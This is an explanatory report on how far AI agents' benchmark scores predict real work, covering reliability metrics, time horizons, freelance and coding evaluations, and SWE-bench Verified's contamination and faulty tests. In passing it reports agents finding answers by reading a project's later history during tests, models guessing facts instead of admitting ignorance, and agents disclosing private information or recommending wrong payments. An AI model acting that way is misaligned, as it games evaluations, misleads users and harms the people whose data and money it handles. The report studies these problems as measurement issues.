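T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. Model B from the earlier example would score 1, while Model A would score 0.88. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, because the formula is meant to separate consistency from ability.

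The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has open-ended questions for a general assistant, and the airline part of τ-bench has customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, that come with a set of rules. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on the structured airline tasks and close to zero on the open-ended ones.

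#### Whether reliability really lagged behind

The finding depends partly on how the formula scores progress. Suppose an older agent always fails a hard task and its successor passes it half the time. The successor is better, but its consistency score on that task is 0, while the older agent's was 1. The score recovers only as the success rate rises from 50% toward 100%. Measured consistency will therefore be poor when models start to solve many new tasks some of the time.

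Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that larger models' runs vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. But smaller models may also look consistent because they fail more tasks every time. Pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure, though it again mixes ability with consistency.

The robustness results don't depend on that formula. Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but rewording the instructions affected some agents much more than others. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan". This weakness is odd by human standards, and it is quick to test for, since an employer can write five versions of a typical request in a few minutes.

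Faulty grading accounted for some of the apparent unreliability. When the researchers removed airline tasks with grading errors, safety and predictability scores improved for almost every model. The study predates GPT-6.2 Astra and the other leaders on Humanity's First Exam, so it doesn't show how reliable those models are as agents.

The reliability a model needs depends on the job. Success on 90% of tasks may be enough for a coding assistant whose user reads every change, but it is not enough for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violation in the study.

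### Time horizons and the 50% threshold

METR measures progress by the length of task that an agent can complete. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 50% time horizon is the task length at which this predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

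Time horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour, and METR's 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

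An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length. Few employers would accept that from an unsupervised worker, so the jobs they can safely delegate are much shorter. If uncorrected errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, the agent's horizon would fall from 27 hours at 50% reliability to about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. These figures are rough illustrations, not METR's results, because METR fits a different curve and real errors don't occur at a constant rate.

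METR also publishes 80% horizons and finds that they have grown at a very similar pace to the 50% ones. It expects the same of stricter thresholds but does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The number of attempts needed to confirm high reliability is a problem for employers too. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in 299 independent attempts in a row, so a few dozen flawless trials are weak evidence that an agent is 99% reliable.

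#### What happens on tasks near the horizon

A 50% success rate can reflect both uneven performance across tasks and inconsistent results between runs. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs per task are too few to show that a model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six more than half the time.

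METR's results are compatible with the Princeton study's because the two groups measure different things. METR measures success on tasks of a given length, which improves whenever a model becomes more capable. Longer horizons imply greater reliability on shorter tasks. Under the constant error rate used above, raising the horizon from one hour to 27 would raise success on one-hour tasks from 50% to about 97%. In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues try to remove capability from the measurement and assess how steady the agent is at whatever level it has reached. An employer with a fixed job to fill should care more about success on tasks as long as the ones in that job, so METR's trend is somewhat encouraging for them.

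These results are encouraging only up to a point, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The people it times are also new to the project, so a task that takes them two hours may take an experienced employee less time. Researchers need to measure success on paid and workplace tasks separately.

### Whether a model knows when it will fail

An unreliable model is much easier to use if users can tell from its stated confidence which answers to check. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the success rate, but it doesn't help users find the 20% that went wrong. That requires discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence on the tasks the model gets right than on those it gets wrong.

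Princeton University reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has moved in different directions on the two benchmarks and in some cases worsened. Developers could improve an overconfident model's calibration by lowering its confidence uniformly, but that wouldn't help anyone find its errors.

Factual questions offer another test, because a model that doesn't know an answer can say so. On its AA-Omniscience benchmark, Artificial Analysis measures a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra and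 Opus ran at their maximum reasoning effort, and Carbon at high effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on Humanity's First Exam, well ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, but it guessed more than five times as often as Gemini when it didn't know a fact. Succeeding consistently and recognizing failure appear to be separate skills, and a model's ranking on one poorly predicts its ranking on the other.

The guessing rate counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all the answers it gives. The other guesses on 4% of them and gives fewer than two wrong answers, or under 3% of its total. Someone using the second model could trust nearly every answer, but would have to look up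 about 38 facts that it left unanswered.

A model can lower this rate by declining questions it could have answered, and one that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so buyers need to see the accuracy next to it. The test also covers recalled facts rather than tasks, and a model that admits it doesn't know a date may still report finishing a job when it hasn't. To test for this, an employer can have the model state its confidence on a sample of the actual work, check all the results, and count how many failures came with high confidence.

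## Comparing benchmark scores with finished work

A model that passes every run of a test may still produce work that an employer can't use. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model completes about 21% of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made of paid freelance projects. Because the two figures come from different tasks, they don't prove that test scores fail to carry over to work. The freelance projects may simply be harder.

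### What a fair comparison needs

The test score and the work result should come from the same model, in the same harness, at about the same date. Models have improved so fast that a 2025 result on real work is weak evidence of how a model released in late 2026 would perform.

The tasks should come from real jobs. *Work Agents* (2026) describes four ways to build them. Experts can write the tasks, or researchers can convert real requests, build tasks around working software, or reproduce a professional's workspace. Expert-written tasks state their requirements most precisely, while reproduced workspaces most closely resemble how people hand over a job. Designers also have to decide which jobs to cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that benchmarks overemphasize skills such as getting information and working with computers. It recommends more tasks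 that involve dealing with other people, and more from management and law, which are highly digitized but underrepresented.

The people who would use the work, or evaluators applying their standard, should judge whether it is good enough. They should judge human work by the same standard, because clients and colleagues send back human work too.

Finally, the comparison should count the cost of checking. Suppose an employer lets an agent try each job first and pays a person to do it whenever the agent fails:

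expected cost = A + V + (1 − s) × H

If a person redoes the job whenever the agent fails, the expected cost is A + V + (1 − s)H, where A is the cost of the agent's attempt, V is the cost of checking it, s is the chance that the work is acceptable, and H is the price of having a person do the job. For a $200 job, with an agent that costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time, a $20 check brings the expected cost to $150, which is $50 less than hiring a person. If checking takes half as long as the job itself and costs $100, the expected cost is $230, and hiring a person from the start would be cheaper. The formula assumes that the check catches every failure, so it underestimates the cost when some are missed. It also assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, so it overestimates the cost when someone can quickly repair the work.

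### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*. People had already completed the projects, which include video animation, architectural drawings, games and data analysis, and most were bought from freelancers. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. An agent received the original brief and files. Three evaluators compared its work with the human version and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

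| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic, which ran Fable 5.2 at high effort. The best result rose from 2.5% of projects to about 40% in thirteen months, so the 2.5% figure is badly out of date as a measure of the state of the art. Even the best model still fails on most of the projects.

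Many of the 2025 failures were crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or empty files in 18%, with some overlap. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes requested, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, particularly when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game.

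The headline rate counts every project equally. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. If agents still do best on the cheaper jobs, Fable 5.2's share of the total value is below its headline rate of 41.3%.

However, the human standard is probably high. Freelancers chose which past work to sell to the researchers, and few would have picked their worst. A second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always match the first, so 41.3% should be compared with an unknown figure below 100%.

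The deliverables have also become harder to judge. In 2025 the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they were rejecting nearly everything. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

Checking took the evaluators 11.4 minutes on average, a tiny fraction of the time the projects took. But they had a finished human version to compare against, which a client using the agent wouldn't have. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, as well as back-end software, which evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. The rate reflects one deliverable per project, so, like pass@1, it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on a similar brief.

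### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a more direct comparison because the same code can go through automatic tests and then to a person who decides whether to use it. In an open-source project, that person is a maintainer, who reviews proposed changes and merges the good ones into the shared code.

METR compared test results with finished work in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR reviewed the code by hand and found none of it ready to merge. The code typically lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or was untidy. METR estimated that a change that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a developer would have taken to do the whole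 task. So the model scored zero on an all-or-nothing standard even though its work could have saved a developer time, at least before counting the time spent on review.

A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), had four maintainers from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark review 296 AI-written changes. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

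A buyer could use this as a rough conversion rate. If an agent of that generation scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, about 35% of its changes would have been mergeable by the adjusted standard. The rate applies only to the agents METR studied, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025. It also reflects a single submission, whereas human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer, then revise and resubmit. An agent that could respond to the same comments would presumably get more of its code accepted.

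Newer benchmarks are designed to score code by the maintainer's standard. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison the following month. METR's "roughly half" covers only code that had already passed the tests, and the tasks differ, so the similarity between the two figures doesn't mean that nothing had improved. But the 49.1% score does show that the best coding models still produce a great deal of code that a maintainer would not merge.

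#### Whether the tools save developers time

METR also measured speed, because whether AI-written code is mergeable doesn't show whether it saves a developer time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (July 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

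With AI, the developers took 19% longer. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterward they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time prompting for, waiting for and reading a lot of code that they threw away. This time is the checking term in the formula above, and the developers didn't notice how large it was.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI tools, because the models it used are almost two years old. Its participants also knew their code unusually well and had the least to gain from help. METR began a second trial in 2025 and reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that developers from the original trial were now about 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). New recruits were about 4% faster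 (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR thought these figures were probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A controlled trial needs people willing to work with or without AI, and they became harder to find as the tools improved, so nobody has an equally clean measurement for current models. The finding about self-assessment remains the most useful, because it gives employers a reason to time the work instead of asking staff whether they feel faster.

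### Professional projects

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, compares one setup on a standard test and on tasks from professional work. The researchers asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, which often represented days or weeks of work. They collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, with outputs ranging from financial workbooks to instructions for machine tools. Programs grade most of the output against the expert's own version. The researchers published about a tenth of the tasks and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

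In June 2026, the best setup was OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5, which fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. Its results differed greatly among the three groups into which the researchers had divided them:

| Group | Number of tasks | Fully passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

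The zero in the bottom row partly reflects the difficulty of the Last-Exam group, which consists of the hardest tasks. Most agents fully pass none of them, though nearly all earn some partial credit. The gap between the last two columns matters more to an employer. On the Near-Term tasks, the agent earned almost two thirds of the available credit but finished little more than a third of the jobs. Partial work has value only if someone can identify what is missing and complete it for less than it would cost to start again.

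The same setup scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. It scored 23.3% on the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that also need no graphical desktop. The model and harness were the same, so neither explains the drop. The professional tasks are longer and harder, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the agent would also do worse on unfamiliar work of equal difficulty. Still, a buyer can't take 82% on a terminal benchmark as the agent's chance of finishing a professional project through the same interface.

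Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. In about three quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. Agents often improvised a script where a professional would have used specialist software. The researchers suspect this is because training covers programming and related work far more thoroughly than specialist professions. They didn't test that explanation, and a model that generalized better might have worked out how to use the software anyway.

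All of these results come from models that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken.

### Everyday tasks in messy folders

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 everyday tasks in November 2026. The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains one of the harnesses in the study, released *ShellBench*. The team grouped more than 10 million user requests to personal assistants, and developers built tasks around common kinds of request. A typical task comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendars, and some are out of date or contradict one another. Each of 12 models tried every task three times at three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five harnesses.

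GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. Overall, the model mattered far more than the harness, but the harness could matter a lot for individual models. For example, Astra scored 65.3% in the Pi harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Because ShellBench repeats each task, it provides evidence about reliability that the Remote Labor Index can't. Astra passed at least one attempt on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. It therefore failed every attempt on about a quarter of tasks and passed only one or two on another quarter. If it had the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, it would have passed all three attempts only 24% of the time. Its failures are therefore concentrated in some tasks, much as on Humanity's First Exam, but an employer who delegated every task that Astra had completed once would still run into failures on the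 tasks it passes only some of the time.

#### How strict grading changes the picture

An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion, and most tasks have seven or eight. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a dinner party. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email mentions a private event there that night, and another restaurant's free table is at a distant branch. The user also wants to know which files settled the budget and timing questions. Across 531 attempts by all the models, the agent chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. Another 331 attempts failed solely because the agent didn't name the required files.

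Whether those 331 attempts were failures depends on the user. Someone planning a dinner would be happy with most of them, but an accountant who needed to trace a figure to its source would not, and the request did ask for the files. More than three quarters of ShellBench's tasks have a criterion of this kind, so its pass rates understate how often agents reach the right answer. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. Such omissions might be easier to fix than a lack of ability, either with better instructions or with a second pass that compares the answer with the request.

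The grader makes mistakes too. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. People who checked a sample of its decisions on single criteria upheld 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. One wrong fail is enough to make an otherwise good piece of work fail overall. When Koc and colleagues had the grader judge 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of the apparent inconsistency in the agents must therefore come from the grading.

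Among attempts that met every criterion for correct work, 9.9% broke a safety requirement, for example by disclosing private information. On a task to reconcile freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. An agent with access to a bank account would need someone to approve each payment, even if its average score was high.

Paying a person to check the agent's work would probably cost more than running the agent. An attempt cost an average of $0.19 with Sol, $0.83 with Fable 5.2 and $1.10 with Astra. Five minutes of checking by someone who earns $30 an hour costs $2.50.

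#### Where two measures of work disagree

Astra and Fable 5.2 are almost level on ShellBench, yet Fable completes about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 5.5 ties with Astra on the Remote Labor Index but is 15 points behind it on ShellBench, at 47.0%. Differences in harness, effort and grading may explain some of this. Both benchmarks are meant to measure realistic work, but scores on one would have been a poor guide to scores on the other. An employer whose work consists of sorting emails and bills should give more weight to ShellBench than to the Remote Labor Index, whose projects include animations and floor plans.

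### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks imitate a job, but a company can also record what happens when its staff delegate their own work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, did this for the company's researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate without human help between August and mid-October was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% on writing the code that runs models for users.

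Both kinds of work are technical and take place in the company that builds the agents. A single figure for "AI research" would have hidden the difference from a manager deciding which work to supervise. Monitoring is probably easier because it mostly means noticing a problem, while code for serving models has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system, though the success rates alone can't confirm this.

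Success has also risen quickly on longer tasks:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure only improvement in the agents. Researchers could raise the success rate by learning what agents do well and sending them more of it, or lower it by growing more confident and sending them harder work. Because staff choose the tasks, the figures also can't predict how agents would do on work that nobody thought worth delegating.

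The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's September figures, people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and that the success charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An agent that finishes a day's work after two corrections may be very useful to a researcher who is there to make them, but the same task counts as a failure for a company that hoped to run the agent unattended overnight.

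### What slow economic impact can show

In November 2025, Sutskever argued that models generalize poorly, citing in part how far their economic impact lagged behind their test scores. This inference depends on the assumption that companies would use models for much more if they were as good as their scores. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues still called the broader impact surprisingly muted, but they mainly blamed benchmarks for not measuring sustained, valuable work.

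But we would also expect strong models to have a slow impact in organizations that are slow to change. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of the time needed to release a product, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing and getting approval. An agent that made the coding ten times as fast would shorten the whole process by only 27%. OpenAI made a similar point about itself in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to rise more slowly because research has many other bottlenecks.

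Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasize such obstacles in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer.

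Usage data show that adoption of the same technology can vary widely. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while adoption elsewhere is lower and more uneven, even though the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Low use is therefore weak evidence of a weak model. But the comparison doesn't prove that only habit holds other companies back. OpenAI's staff have work that suits the tool and colleagues who built it, so other companies might get less from Codex even if they used it as much.

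Direct tests of finished work are better evidence of what models can do than economic statistics are. A company would get little from a model that can't do its work, one that does it only some of the time, or one that nobody has taught the staff to use, and economic statistics wouldn't distinguish these cases. In late 2025, direct tests supported Sutskever's premise, since the best agent completed one freelance project in 40, and reorganizing a company wouldn't have made it a competent freelancer. A year later, the best model completed 41.3%, so slow adoption is a more plausible part of the explanation for limited economic gains. Neither result shows why the models fail.

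The revenue of AI companies, by contrast, suggests that the models are useful. According to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Customers don't usually increase their spending that fast on something useless. But they can misjudge what they gain, as the developers in METR's study did when they felt faster but worked more slowly. They may also be paying for help that they check line by line. High revenue is good evidence that people find the models worth paying for, but a company that wants to remove the person who checks the work would still have to measure how often that person finds a mistake.

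## Checking whether the benchmark itself is at fault

When a model scores well on a benchmark and then does badly at work, the benchmark may have mismeasured its ability. The benchmark's questions may have leaked into the training data, its scoring may be wrong, or its tasks may have little in common with the job. The tester may also have run the model in a way that lowered its performance. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them, so a benchmark can have several and still produce a plausible score.

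The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified is an unusually well-documented case. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped using it eighteen months later, for reasons it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### What SWE-bench Verified measured

Each of the 500 problems comes from an issue, usually a bug report, that the maintainers of an open-source Python project had already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. The change must pass all the tests, including those that check whether it broke anything else.

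OpenAI selected the problems from SWE-bench, an older benchmark in which some descriptions were vague and some tests rejected correct fixes. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI removed those with these flaws.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 33.2% in a harness that suited it, and that Claude 3.7 reached 70.2% the following year. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems.

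### Contamination

Contamination shows up as a higher score on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty. Matching the difficulty is hard but necessary, because even an uncontaminated model will score lower if the new questions are harder. A tester can check the match by giving both sets to people, or to a model that finished training before the published questions appeared.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 89 coding tasks and on versions of those tasks with slightly different requirements or starting code. Their scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points on the changed versions, or about 12 and 14 tasks. Small changes can make a task harder, so the drops alone don't prove contamination. As more direct evidence, the study found that models that had only been pretrained reproduced complete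 benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

OpenAI also looked for this kind of recall. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each SWE-bench Verified problem and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, while another model checked their answers for details that the questions hadn't revealed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID number. Recall like this proves that the problem was in a model's training data, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score.

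Some of what looks like recall is good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models could name the relevant file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time outside it. Only the difference between the two figures is evidence that the models remember the benchmark.

New questions reduce contamination but don't rule it out, because programmers reuse old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three older models on 580 code repositories that were newer than the models' reported training data. It flagged 68 to 82 of the repositories (12% to 14%) as probably memorized. Its statistical threshold would flag up to 5% of clean repositories by chance, so the true share is probably lower.

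Contamination may matter little to a buyer who only wants to know which model is better. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original questions with paraphrases and newly generated equivalents on 47 public models. Contamination raised scores but rarely changed the ranking, because most models benefited by similar amounts. However, the benchmarks were older sets of short questions, such as GSM8K and MMLU, and the result may not hold for agents. It is also little help to an employer who needs to know whether a model will succeed 80% of the time or 65%.

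An agent can also find the answer during the test, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents read the project's later history, which contained the human-written fix. Evidence of this appears in the log of the agent's commands. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes deleting the later history and blocking network access as precautions.

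### Faulty scoring

To find scoring errors, an auditor checks a sample of rejected answers for correct ones and a sample of accepted answers for wrong ones. OpenAI started with the failures, reviewing the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests check all three, but the description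 covers only one.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, all of which had given a strong model trouble. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the unaudited problems may include more. Brand and Denain had inspected 40 problems that leading systems failed and estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole set. OpenAI used more reviewers on more problems and found more errors, so a low published error rate may only mean that nobody has checked thoroughly. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

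If all 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced it. Bad tests increased the advantage from contamination, because a model that had memorized the original fix could supply names that no one could work out from the description.

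OpenAI stopped reporting the scores because of this combination. It concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of recall and no complete copy of a repair. SWE-bench Pro was a stopgap and still has some contamination. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7, it screened both benchmarks for problems the model seemed to have memorized and left those problems out of its headline figures.

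Accepted answers also need checking. SWE-bench Verified runs only tests in the files that the original programmer changed, so a repair can break something elsewhere and still pass. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes in METR's 2026 study.

Other benchmarks have scoring faults. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) cites a review of popular benchmarks that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models tend to score higher on contaminated multiple-choice questions and lower on badly written ones. A benchmark with both kinds of question could have a reasonable average score only because the two errors offset each other.

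### Narrow sampling and construct validity

A benchmark can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are secret and its scoring is perfect. Designers favor tasks that are self-contained and easy to score, and most work isn't like that. An employer can check for this by sorting the benchmark's tasks by type and length and comparing the mix with the job's.

SWE-bench Verified has a lopsided mix of problems. Nearly half come from Django, and five projects supply more than 80%. Engineers estimated that someone who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the problems, less than an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three problems. Brand and Denain also point out that screening for clear descriptions made scoring fairer but removed the vague requests that engineers deal with every day.

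The mix of task lengths can have a large effect on a score. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks that take under an hour and 30% of longer ones. It would score about 85% on a benchmark with SWE-bench Verified's mix. The same agent would complete only 60% of tasks for a team where half of them take longer than an hour.

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences, using 29 expert reviewers. They describe a benchmark as a series of steps in which its designers name an ability, choose tasks to represent it, decide how to score them, and then make a claim about the ability. The claim fails if any earlier step is flawed.

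The reviewers found weaknesses in almost every benchmark. Most papers defined the ability they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many reported differences may be noise. Just 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

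Convenient questions can bias a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Students take the AIME mathematics exam without a calculator, so the exam uses numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on it won't predict how a model handles the awkward numbers in a company's accounts.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. Its designers presented its word problems as a test of informal reasoning, but solving them also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a wrong answer might reflect a weakness in either. The reviewers judged GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but wanted more support for claims about reasoning in general. They were assessing the benchmark's design rather than its individual questions, so their verdict doesn't contradict the 42% figure for invalid questions.

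The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it misses most agent benchmarks and those that companies publish themselves. Some newer benchmarks, such as the Remote Labor Index, use complete paid projects. But benchmark designers still face pressure to choose convenient tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes a side effect of this, which is that specifying a task precisely enough to score also makes it precise enough to train on.

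### Conditions that make a score too low

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It may refuse a request on policy grounds, get stuck at a CAPTCHA, or lose its connection to a server. These failures appear in the logs. Other conditions are harder to spot, but evaluators can find them by varying one at a time and checking whether the score changes.

The harness is the obvious thing to check first. Brand and Denain found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Some models couldn't operate the tools they were given, and those runs counted as failures. Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores improved significantly with no change to the models.

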